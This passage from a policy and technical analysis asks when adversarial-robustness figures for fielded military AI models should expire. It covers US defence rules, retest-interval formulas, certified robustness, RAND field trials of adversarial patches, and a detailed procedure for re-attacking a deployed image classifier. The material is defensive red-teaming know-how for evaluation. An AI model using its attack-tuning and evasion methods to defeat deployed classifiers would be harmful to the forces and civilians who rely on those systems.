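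Section 5(f) of the White House memorandum matters more for robustness figures. It orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, including methods for the "sustainment of high-security AI systems". These methods would be the natural place to say when a new attack requires a new test. The memorandum provides for publishing them only "where appropriate", so suppliers may not see all of them.

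Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, and that no adversary can "disable or degrade" such a system. Taken literally, the second requirement is one that no attacked image classifier in this field's public record would meet, since researchers have degraded all of them to some extent. The limit on modifications is more practical. If it works, more military models will stay frozen between approved updates, and new attacks will play a larger part in making their robustness figures out of date.

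The memorandum's definition of robustness is less helpful. Section 6(j) defines it as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including conditions outside those intended. The definition covers an unexpected snowstorm at least as well as an enemy searching for the worst possible input. A supplier could therefore report good results on blurred and badly lit pictures and claim robustness without running any attacks.

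### Threat thresholds, central oversight and the Strategic Cybersecurity Program

Defence planners use critical intelligence parameters for systems that stay the same while the enemy improves. A programme sets each parameter in advance as a threshold in an opponent's capability that, if crossed, could seriously reduce the system's effectiveness or survivability. For an aircraft, the threshold might be the range at which a certain radar can detect it. Intelligence analysts watch for signs that an opponent has crossed the threshold and warn the programme, which then works out the consequences.

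The ministry could set a parameter of this kind for its classifier, such as evidence that an opponent has begun to paint misleading patterns on its ships. Such a parameter would work less well for attacks from the research literature, because analysts look for what an opponent has built or bought, and copying a published attack may leave nothing for them to see. A warning also starts an analysis, which may not lead to a test.

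Oversight by DOT&E is another way a new attack could lead to a test. The office keeps a list of programmes whose operational and live-fire test plans it must approve. DOT&E states that programmes will stay on the list if they plan substantive changes to their capabilities "or the threat changes". A new attack could therefore keep a programme under outside oversight even if its system has not changed. This is useful because the program manager has to pay for any re-attack and take the blame for a bad result. But most small software purchases are unlikely to be on the list, and oversight does not itself test the system. The office also has fewer people, because Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by roughly half in May 2025.

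The Strategic Cybersecurity Program reaches weapons already in service more directly. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for 2018 to find and reduce cyber weaknesses in the country's most important weapons and missions. The program might re-examine a model inside one of those weapons, whatever the model's own test strategy contains. Both manuals mention the program only to require senior officials to coordinate with it, in paragraph 2.5.b of the AI manual and paragraph 2.1.e(2) of the cyber manual. Neither gives a program manager a way to send it a model because someone has published a new attack. Since the program covers cyber weaknesses, the doubt about painted patterns applies here too.

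### Faster fielding and new test organisations in 2026

Recent orders put programmes under pressure to test less often. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of equipment that detects and stops drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". A robustness test is not a weapons safety review, so the memorandum does not forbid repeating one on a fielded system. But if officials applied the same wording to AI testing, they would have to decide whether a new attack is a material change. A new attack can create risk without any change to the system, and the wording seems to require both a change and new risk.

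The memorandum also requires approvers to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. This saves time, but a robustness figure can pass to new users as it grows older, which is the same danger as with a composite smart card. The memorandum also tells approvers to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. A time-limited approval at least makes somebody look at the evidence again. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November, so anyone relying on the exact wording should use that version.

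The people who would order a re-attack may also change. Two days after the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a combatant command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies two bodies to watch: a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems for development testing, and a joint task force for operational testing. The office will also try a new way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

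Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorisation bill for 2027 would go further by creating a similar command with authority over operational testing. Only the Senate committee's version contains the provision, so it may not become law. If it does, the command that wants the equipment would also control some of its tests. The command might re-attack models sooner, because its own troops would suffer if a model failed. But the tests could also become less independent, which would make bad results easier to ignore.

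### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout an AI system's life, within the uses its owners have defined. The US manual's definition of "reliable" has almost the same wording. Repeating adversarial attacks on a fielded model would satisfy this principle, but so would checking only its ordinary accuracy once a year. An ally that wants repeat attacks has to require them in its national rules.

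In the United Kingdom, the main text is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, which also covers a system's whole life. A British programme can avoid most of the American arguments over wording if its test plan states whether "threat" includes a published method that no opponent has yet used, whether attacks on inputs include physical patterns, and who must decide whether to re-attack a model that has not changed.

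## Whether a robustness figure should expire, and by what rule

US defence policy leaves each programme to decide whether a robustness figure expires. A system can stay in use after its figure expires, as encryption modules can after they move to NIST's historical list. If the ministry's 60% figure expires, the classifier can go on sorting pictures, but nobody may cite the figure to order more copies, use the model for a more dangerous task or give it to an ally until someone has retested the model.

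### Five possible rules

A fixed expiry date is the simplest rule, and it works even if nobody is following new research. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines got permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a fixed date seems safer there than a rule that relies on someone noticing a new paper. But a fixed date takes no account of events, so an attack that appears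 a week after the test may go untried until the figure expires, and a model that faces no new attacks gets a test it did not need.

With a trigger, the buyer tests again when something relevant happens, such as the publication of an attack that fits the threat model, the theft of the model's parameters, or a successful attack on a similar model. The money then goes to the models whose risk has changed. But someone has to read the literature and have the authority to order a test. If that person moves to another post, the rule stops working and nobody may notice. An attack that an opponent keeps secret sets off no trigger. (A scheduled test would not include it either, unless the testers happened to rediscover it.)

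Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, recommend using dates and triggers together in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Their framework requires a programme to reassess a fielded system at regular intervals, after major changes, and after someone identifies a possible risk that was unforeseen. A new attack on a frozen model fits the last case. The programme must specify the frequency and the triggering events in its plan, but the framework suggests no numbers. The best argument for combining the two is that triggers allow a quick response to attacks that people notice, and dates limit how long a system can go untested against attacks that they miss.

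A buyer could also let the figure stand indefinitely, provided that it always appears with its date and attack suite. "Sixty of 100 images survived suite A, version 1.0" will still be true in 2036. An end date can mislead, because people may assume that the figure is good until then. Leaving the figure without an end date works well for readers who know what a suite is, but a commander who sees "60% robust" on a briefing slide will probably not ask which year's attacks it covers. This rule also never requires anyone to run another test.

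Finally, the buyer can demand more robustness at acceptance than it needs and then leave the model alone. This suits equipment that is hard to recall, such as a munition that will be stored for ten years. The buyer also sets the requirement before delivery, when it can still refuse the product. The difficulty is deciding how much extra to demand.

### Calculating the interval

Call a new attack damaging if it would take the model's figure below the contract's minimum, which is 55% for the ministry. Suppose that damaging attacks appear at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none appears in T years is then e^(−λT). If the buyer will accept a probability p that at least one appears before the next test, then

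1 − e^(−λT) = p, so T = −ln(1 − p)/λ

With an assumed rate of 0.3 a year and an accepted risk of 20%, T = −ln(0.8)/0.3 = 0.223/0.3 = 0.74 years, or about nine months. Halving the rate doubles the interval, and doubling the rate halves it:

| Assumed rate | 10% risk accepted | 20% risk accepted | 50% risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 a year | 8 months | 18 months | 55 months |
| 0.3 a year | 4 months | 9 months | 28 months |
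| 0.6 a year | 2 months | 4.5 months | 14 months |

A five-year term, the usual maximum for an EU smart-card certificate, would carry a 78% risk at 0.3 a year.

The 20% is the chance that a damaging attack appears before the next test, not the chance that an opponent uses it. Such an attack will usually appear partway through the interval, so averaged over many nine-month intervals, including those with no such attack, the model's figure would be too high without the ministry knowing for about 28 days per interval, or 10% of the time.

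Nobody has measured the 0.3 rate. No new attack lowered the figure by five points in the four and a half years of the public MNIST challenge. But even if such attacks appeared at a rate of 0.67 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so the challenge is compatible with every row of the table. The challenge also used a well-trained model, and the rate for a badly tested one could be far higher.

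The rate may not be constant either. Improvements on the MNIST model became smaller each year, which suggests that the interval could lengthen as a model ages. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force expected attacks on AI to develop as cyber attacks did in the early 2000s, with rapid change at first and more comprehensive defences later. AI agents that write attacks could raise the rate again. New attacks also tend to cluster, because one good idea produces several variants. A buyer should treat the nine months as a first guess and revise it after each re-attack.

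The ministry can also use the formula to calculate how much longer a trigger lets it wait between tests. If someone watching the literature catches half of all damaging attacks as they appear, the scheduled test has to catch only the other half. The rate in the formula drops to 0.15, and the ministry can test every 18 months for the same 20% risk. But if that person stops watching, the risk over those 18 months rises to 36%. A buyer that relies on a trigger to lengthen the interval should therefore check periodically that someone is still watching the literature.

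### Calculating the margin

Suppose the ministry wants its classifier to withstand attack on at least 55% of images after five years without another test. Judging by the two public challenges, a reasonable guess is that new attacks lower the score of a model that has passed a strong test by half a point a year, or 2.5 points over five years. The score could also be too high by chance, because the test images are only a sample of those the model will see. With 1,000 test images, adding another 2.5 points keeps the risk of that error to about one in twenty. The requirement at acceptance is then 55 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 60%.

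With the ministry's 100 images, the allowance for luck is about 8 points, and the requirement rises to roughly 65%. The classifier scored 60%, so it would not have passed. Labelling another 900 images is probably cheaper than finding a classifier five points more robust.

This calculation is useless if the first test was weak. A 10-point margin would have covered 36 of the 49 deterministic models in Croce and Hein's re-test, and a 30-point margin would have covered only five more.

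A high requirement can select some of the weakest models. If a buyer in early 2020 had required 65% on CIFAR-10 and trusted the published figures, only two models in that study would have qualified, and both were among the weakest under AutoAttack. No model would have qualified if the buyer had run AutoAttack itself. A margin therefore depends on a strong test and on suppliers having a robust enough model.

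A larger margin can partly substitute for more frequent testing, because fewer new attacks exceed it. If half the attacks that lower the model's robustness figure by more than 5 points also lower it by more than 10, raising the margin from 5 points to 10 would halve the rate at which new attacks exceed the margin and lengthen the ministry's interval from nine months to 18.

### Certified robustness as an alternative

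A certificate could sometimes replace an expiry date, because new attacks within a valid certificate's bound cannot weaken it. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model is proven to classify correctly under every permitted change. If it is 55% or more, the ministry need not re-attack the frozen model under that threat model. If it is 45%, the measured 60% can still fall, but by no more than 15 points.

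The bound is often much smaller than a buyer needs, as the formula for randomized smoothing shows. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give it as

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here r is the size of change the proof covers and σ is the amount of random noise added to the image. The model labels many noisy copies, and at least a share p₁ of them get the most common answer and at most p₂ get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then r = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

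This r measures the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the ministry's rule lets each one change by up to 8/255, so the total change can reach √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. The certificate covers less than a fifth of that distance. The gap is wider for larger pictures, such as most overhead imagery. With four times as much noise, the certificate would cover the full distance for a CIFAR-10 picture if about 96% of the noisy copies got the same answer, but that much noise makes pictures much harder to classify. The proof is also statistical, because testers estimate p₁ and p₂ from a sample of noisy copies.

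Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works at Australia's defence research organisation, warn that a certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change. A classifier that gave every picture the same answer would receive certificates everywhere and be useless. This is not a problem in an acceptance test, where testers know the right answers and count only correct ones. In service nobody knows the right answer, and an image that an opponent has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong one. An attacker who can see the certificates can also use them to help find a change that works, so the buyer should keep them from outsiders.

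The proof also does not cover attacks outside its bound. Cullen and colleagues note that these certificates are unlikely to cover an image the attacker has rotated. A pattern painted on a ship's deck is outside the bound too, because it changes the pixels it covers by far too much. A buyer with a good certificate could drop the end date for small digital changes, but would still need an end date for all other attacks. The certificate lapses when anyone changes the model.

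### Spending the money on the first test

If most large falls in robustness figures come from weak tests, a buyer might do better to pay for one excellent test at acceptance and skip the later ones. This objection is largely right about what to fund first, since more restarts before delivery would have shown the ministry that its classifier fell short.

But the buyer cannot easily tell whether its own test was excellent, so a second team is a good check. In Croce and Hein's study, 13 of 49 figures, or 27%, were more than 10 points too high. Suppose an acceptance figure carries the same risk, and an independent second team would have an 80% chance of exposing a figure that inflated. If the second team finds nothing, the risk falls from 27% to about 7%. A third test that also finds nothing lowers it to between 1% and 2%. The 27% comes from inventors testing their own defences, so the starting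 risk for a buyer's team should be lower, and the 80% is a guess. Even so, the second test removes most of the risk, far more than the third does.

The ministry should therefore buy only two independent tests before it accepts the model. More spending at acceptance cannot protect it against attack methods that have not been invented yet, as BPDA had not been in 2017. To deal with new methods, the ministry needs an expiry date for the robustness figure or a trigger for retesting.

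### Laboratory attacks and field conditions

Many published attacks may not work outside a laboratory. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation RAND, studied this for an enemy who wants to hide a valuable vehicle from aerial surveillance. The researchers designed patches against three object detectors, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of each. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three.

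The RAND team then fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through the desert and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. The patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to fool aircraft at realistic distances.

They found simpler methods for other sensors too. Small metal reflectors cut a radar detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, from 57% to 32%, though retraining brought it back to 56%. A sophisticated attack on recorded speech lowered a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that academic attacks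 may fail in real situations, and that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often easier for someone who already has access to it.

On this view, a buyer who re-tests after every alarming paper wastes money and should wait for intelligence that an opponent has built an attack. The RAND results are good evidence against panicking over printed patches on moving vehicles, but weaker evidence for waiting for such intelligence before re-testing.

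The study covered only attempts to hide objects, not decoys. It also left out opponents who alter the data inside the network, because someone with that access could do more destructive things. But an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed might prefer to change a few pixels. The National Academies committee thought the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems came through cyber access. An opponent with such access could use the digital attacks that reduced detection to nearly zero.

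One of the RAND calculations also looks too optimistic. The team estimated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames a second. The team states in a note that this assumes errors in successive frames are unrelated. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could go undetected for much longer.

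A judgement that an attack is infeasible can also go out of date. The speech attack in the study needed full knowledge of the target and failed when the audio was sent by radio. During the study, other researchers published FAKEBOB, which only needs to query the target. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests played through the air, though these took place in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the speaker.

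Intelligence may also arrive late, because an attack that hides a vehicle leaves no detection for anyone to question. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues expect the time it takes to notice an attack on an AI system to vary widely, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. They advise following the literature, recording what information and equipment each attack requires, and reproducing attacks in simulation or physically. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

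That advice suggests that when a new paper describes an attack that fits the threat model, testers should first make a short attempt to reproduce it on a copy of the model, under conditions like those in service. If the attempt works, the buyer should order a full re-attack. Intelligence that an opponent is preparing such an attack should make the re-attack urgent, but the re-attack should go ahead even without that intelligence. The feasibility objection is weak for language-model agents, because an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it.

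### Whether repeat tests slow fielding

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute, so the board could waive an expiry date that exists only in department policy. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers of this kind "operational risks". According to ExecutiveGov, his September memorandum on counter-drone equipment similarly requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

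If the ministry withdrew its classifier for two months every time its robustness figure expired, analysts would have to sort the pictures by hand and might miss a real threat. The delay could do more harm than an attack that no opponent ever uses.

The argument applies to rules that bar a model from use until it has been tested. A re-attack can run on a copy while the original stays in service, so it need not cause delay unless the result is bad. Kapusta and colleagues, who also want faster fielding, attribute much of the delay to separate offices that each make developers rerun the same tests or write slightly different reports. A single re-attack record that every office accepts would save time. Their paper came out about ten months before Hegseth's strategy, but the two share the aims of less duplication and quicker decisions.

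The president's position is less clear. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes his June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's testing requirement as a departure from earlier guidance. The text supports both readings, because the White House ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test rigorously. A programme manager who wants to keep repeat tests can cite the order to test, and has a much stronger case if the model can stay in use during them.

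Project Agincourt might provide another chance to test robustness. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which autonomous systems the department expands and which it cuts. An exercise that included a team attacking the models would provide new evidence with little extra delay, but not a new robustness figure, because exercises test the whole system in conditions that nobody can repeat exactly.

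### Changing tests and short-lived models

If the suite changes every year, a buyer may be unable to compare results from different years. For a frozen model, reporting two figures solves this, one for the original suite and one for the original suite plus everything added since. The difference between them is the effect of the new attacks.

Comparing different models is harder, because a new test suite may lower one model's score by three points and another's by thirty. Testers therefore cannot link old and new figures the way statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index and measure both baskets in the same month. To find out whether this year's classifier is more robust than its predecessor, testers have to run the newest suite on both, so they need to keep a working copy of the old classifier.

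For agents, public competitions may provide new attacks on a regular schedule. Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat theirs every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, because they believe fixed tests go out of date too quickly. They share the full attack data with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and offer to run the curated set of attacks for other researchers on request. A military buyer could retest after each round. It should not treat a change in the headline success rate as a trend, however, since the scenarios, models and participants will all have changed. An older model that the buyer still uses will probably no longer be included in the competition, so the buyer would have to test it against the new attacks separately.

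An expiry date might be pointless if models are replaced before they reach it. Hegseth's January strategy calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. At the assumed rate of 0.3 damaging attacks a year, the chance that one appears within 30 days is only about 2.4%, so an expiry date adds almost nothing for a model that really is replaced after a month.

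Monthly replacement gives the buyer a different problem, because the old model's figure is not reliable evidence of the new model's robustness. The buyer needs twelve first tests a year instead of one or two re-attacks, and a programme in a hurry may be tempted to reuse the old figure. Replacements also get delayed, and a classifier built into a drone or a ground station may stay in use for years. An expiry date still covers a model whose replacement never arrives, and it adds no work when the replacement is on time.

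Keeping spare models to swap in after a leak may add little protection. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% accuracy. An attacker with its parameters cut that to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. The team then split the training data among three models so that two could stay in reserve. Because each model had learned from only a third of the data, each kept just 10% to 12% accuracy against the second attacker, hardly better than the leaked original's 8%.

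### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on what happens when the model fails, how well the opponent knows it, and how soon a new version will replace it. In the table below, the consequence is high if an error can get someone killed before a person checks it, and low if a person checks every output and an error mostly wastes time. Access is wide if an opponent has a copy of the model or can query it freely, and limited otherwise.

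The intervals come from the formula, with an accepted risk of 20% where the consequence is high and 50% where it is low. The rate is 0.3 a year for wide access. It is halved to 0.15 for limited access, on the assumption that half the damaging attacks would fail without good knowledge of the model.

| Consequence | Attacker access | New version arrives before the date | Model stays in service longer |
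|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wide | Test each version before use, with triggers in between | Expiry after 9 months, plus triggers |
| High | Limited | Test each version before use, with triggers in between | Expiry after 18 months, plus triggers |
| Low | Wide | Dated figure for each version | Expiry after 28 months |
| Low | Limited | Dated figure for each major version | Dated figure with no expiry |

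In the last row the formula gives about four and a half years, by which time most software will have changed anyway. Halving the rate for limited access may be too lenient, since RAND's uninformed attacker did nearly as much damage as the informed one. A cautious buyer could use the "wide" rows throughout. Any buyer of a language-model agent should use them if the agent runs on a commercial model that anyone can query.

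A margin can replace an expiry date only where nobody can re-test or update the model, and only after two strong tests. A certificate that meets the contract's minimum makes an expiry date unnecessary for the changes it covers.

The ministry's classifier belongs in the second row, where a figure lasts 18 months, if its output can reach a target list unchecked and no opponent has a copy. If an opponent captures a copy in the twelfth month, the 60% is still correct for suite A, because the test team assumed an attacker with the parameters. But the capture moves the classifier to the first row, where a figure lasts nine months, so the new test is already three months overdue.

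## Repeating the attack on a fielded model

When a robustness figure expires or a new attack triggers a re-test, the ministry's test team could simply download the latest attacks and run them. But if the score fell, nobody would know whether the attacks had improved, the model had changed or the team had made a mistake. The following order lets the team check the model and the test set-up before it tries anything new:

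1. Confirm which version of the model is in service.
2. Restore the original test images and test environment.
3. Run the original suite and check that it reproduces the original figure.
4. Add suitable attacks from the research published since the last test.
5. Tune at least one attack to this particular model.
6. Run the updated suite and save every altered image that succeeds.
7. Compare the old and new results image by image.
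8. Report the figures for both suites.
9. Decide what to do with the model.

Suppose the ministry has bought a second classifier and tested it on 2,000 images, having found 100 too few. At delivery, the classifier withstood every attack in the suite on 1,300 of them, or 65.0%, and the contract minimum was 60%. Under the same threat model as before, the attacker has the parameters and may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The 65.0% figure expires eighteen months after delivery.

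### Reproducing the original figure

The team should take the model from a unit in service, because the archived copy shows only what the ministry bought. It should then compare the checksums of the parameter file and the surrounding software with those in the acceptance record. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the rapid pace of configuration changes as one reason testers cannot generalise from particular tests. An update may have reached only some units, so the team should check several.

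A mismatch may mean that the supplier retrained the model, or that someone compressed it or converted it to another format to run on a drone's small processor. Paragraph 3.2.b(3)(c) of the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems tells evaluators to consider the effects of such changes. The team should run the original suite on both the archived model and the converted one to measure the effect. Compression can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so the converted model may score higher without being harder to fool. The team can check for this with little extra work by testing the converted model on the altered images that fooled the archived one.

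If the supplier hosts the model on its own computers, the ministry has no file to check. The team can submit the original, unaltered images and compare the answers and confidence scores with the recorded ones, though a match does not prove that nothing has changed.

The supplier must also never have had access to the test images. Paragraph 3.2.b(1)(a)4 of the manual forbids testers to share independent test data with developers. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office (CDAO), warns testers that they will almost certainly split training and test data wrongly the first time, and advises them to save data for later. At delivery, the ministry set aside another 2,000 labelled images, which nobody has used.

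Changes to the test environment are easy to overlook. A newer image library may resize pictures slightly differently, or a new processor may round numbers differently. The acceptance team should therefore have stored a working copy of the whole environment.

The saved altered images are the best test of whether the environment matches the original. Suppose the classifier got 500 images right without attack but wrong after the original suite altered them. If the model is deterministic, all 500 altered images should fool it again. If 498 do, rounding is a plausible explanation for the other two. If only 430 do, the team should stop and find out what has changed. After this check, the team reruns the original suite to confirm that the attack software still works too.

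### Admitting new attacks to the suite

A workable rule is to add a published attack to the test suite if it fits the threat model, someone has reproduced its results, an opponent could deliver it through the sensor, and it causes errors on images where the old suite's attacks failed.

HEART sorts its attacks by whether they can be carried out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they need white-box access, so a tester can use its categories for a first check against the threat model. If an attack falls outside the threat model but still looks dangerous, such as a good method for painting misleading patterns on ships, the team should report it to whoever owns the threat model.

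Reproducing a paper's original result matters mainly when its attack fails on the fielded model. If an altered image obeys the pixel rule and fools the model, the attack has worked, and the ministry should count that image at once, regardless of the paper's quality. If the attack never fools the model, the team's copy of the attack may be faulty, so the team should first run it on a public model from the original paper and check that it gets a similar result.

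Whether an attack has to get through the sensor depends on where the attacker is. A printed pattern has to work when photographed from a realistic distance. An intruder who edits the picture after it is taken avoids that problem, but the edits still have to survive every step between the intruder and the model. Many attacks calculate changes in fractions of a brightness step, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so the team should round the altered images, save them in the format used in service, load them again and count only those that still work.

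To find out whether an attack breaks anything new, the team can try it on 100 of the 1,300 surviving images. If the attack would break 5% of the survivors, the trial has less than a 1% chance of missing it. If it would break only 1%, which is 13 images or 0.65 points of robust accuracy, the trial has a 37% chance of missing it. That risk is acceptable when the figure is well above the minimum, but a team close to the minimum should use all 1,300. The team can leave an attack that adds nothing out of the suite to save computing time on the next test, but should keep it on file because it may work on the next version of the model.

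The ministry could include the Margin Decomposition attack in its suite. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the attack gave stronger results than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Catching faulty attack code

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers, using code from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query was one run of the model or one gradient calculation.

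They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, they recorded the smallest change with which any attack had fooled the model. They then calculated

ξ = (C − A) / (C − A*)

Here A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against permitted change size for the implementation being scored. A* is the same area using the best attack result for each image. C is the area if no attack ever worked, which is the accuracy without attack multiplied by the change size at which the best results leave no image correctly classified. With invented values of C = 14.4, A = 6.4 and A* = 4.4, ξ is 8/10, or 80%.

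On CIFAR-10, under a pixel rule like the ministry's, the best implementation was a version of APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. It scored 97.6%. No implementation reached 100%, which is a good reason to run several attacks and combine the results.

The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. Plain APGD scored 97.5% in its inventors' code but 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). When the limit was on the sum of all the pixel changes instead, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. This matters particularly to defence testers because HEART is an extension of ART, and the CDAO slides include ART in the Pentagon's toolset for testing models.

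By default, ART's version restarted its search five times, while the original started only once, so ART's version used up its queries before it had tried smaller changes. A team with no query limit might see little difference between the two, so these scores do not show that ART's version is useless. The inventors' code is also not always the safer choice. On ImageNet, under the same kind of pixel rule, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default.

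A quick check catches many of these problems. The team can remove the limit on how much the attack may change an image. Every attack should then succeed on every image, because it could replace the whole picture. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. Under the pixel rule on CIFAR-10, ART's APGD reached 94.5%, and one library's version of the BB attack reached only 42.9%. The team can also run each attack on an undefended model, whose accuracy should drop to almost nothing.

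*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit attack code before they use it. Its benchmark can help a buyer choose gradient attacks for an image classifier, but it does not cover printed patches, object detectors or language-model agents. The benchmark's score also averages over all sizes of change, so the top-ranked attack may not be the best one for changes of 8 steps.

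The ministry could record the smallest successful change for each image, as the benchmark does. If an attack fails on an image at 8 steps but succeeds at 9, that image is probably one of the next that improved attacks will break.

Talluri's software runs a fast screening test for gradient masking before it starts attacks that take a lot of computation. In gradient masking, the model's gradients mislead an attack about which way to change the pixels, so the model looks robust when it is not. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. The figure comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, so a team might use such a screen to decide where to look more closely, but not which attacks to skip.

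### Tuning an attack to the model

Standard attacks use much the same settings on every model, so the team also has to design at least one attack specifically for this classifier. Tramèr and colleagues first read a defence's description and source code and write down reasons it might still fail. They then choose a loss function and a way to maximise it, run the attack, and use the result to revise both. They start with the simplest attack they can and add parts only when it fails, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack.

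Tests often go wrong in the choice of loss function. In many of the evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues examined, a high loss did not reliably mean that the model was wrong, so even a perfect search could end on an image that the model classified correctly.

The attack's search method can also be wrong for the defence. For example, one defence in the study keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient is useless for guiding the search. In some such cases, an attack that only submits images and reads the scores works better than one that uses the network's parameters. If a defence tries to detect altered images, the attacker can adjust the target image until the network's internal values match those for a normal picture of another class.

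The team repeating the attack should have the notes from the first test. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the successful attack, without saying how anyone found it or what had failed. A record of failed ideas helps the second team avoid repeating them, though some may work with newer techniques. The team should not just rerun the old tuned attack, because the 65.0% already includes its results.

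### Comparing the results

The original suite again leaves 1,300 images. The updated suite breaks 180 of them, as follows:

| Attacks run | Images newly broken | Images left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | – | 1,300 | 65.0% |
| Same methods with more steps and restarts | 70 | 1,230 | 61.5% |
| Newly admitted attacks | 80 | 1,150 | 57.5% |
| Attack tuned to this model | 30 | 1,120 | 56.0% |

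The minimum of 60% corresponds to 1,200 of the 2,000 images, and the model now falls 80 short. The new figure of 56% has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2.2 points, from 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/2,000), so on other images from the same source it would probably lie between 53.8% and 58.2%. Because the whole interval is below 60%, the supplier cannot plausibly blame an unlucky choice of images. Without the tuned attack, the figure is 57.5% and the top of its interval is 59.7%, so disputing that attack would not help the supplier either.

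The row for the original methods shows that the model would still have passed at delivery if the first team had run them harder, so the newer attacks appear to have caused the failure. But if the tuned attack uses only techniques that existed at delivery, it might have been enough to fail the model then. In that case, the team should also run it straight after the original methods, before the newly published attacks.

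Comparing the two tests image by image measures the fall more precisely. The margin on the 9.0-point fall is about 1.3 points either way, compared with about 3.0 if the tests had used separate sets of 2,000 images. The supplier can check the 180 altered images itself, and the ministry can look for a pattern in them.

The report should give both figures, 65.0% under version 1.0 of the suite and 56.0% under version 2.0. The unchanged 65.0% shows that the model and the test set-up still behave as they did at delivery. The 56.0% is the figure to use for decisions.

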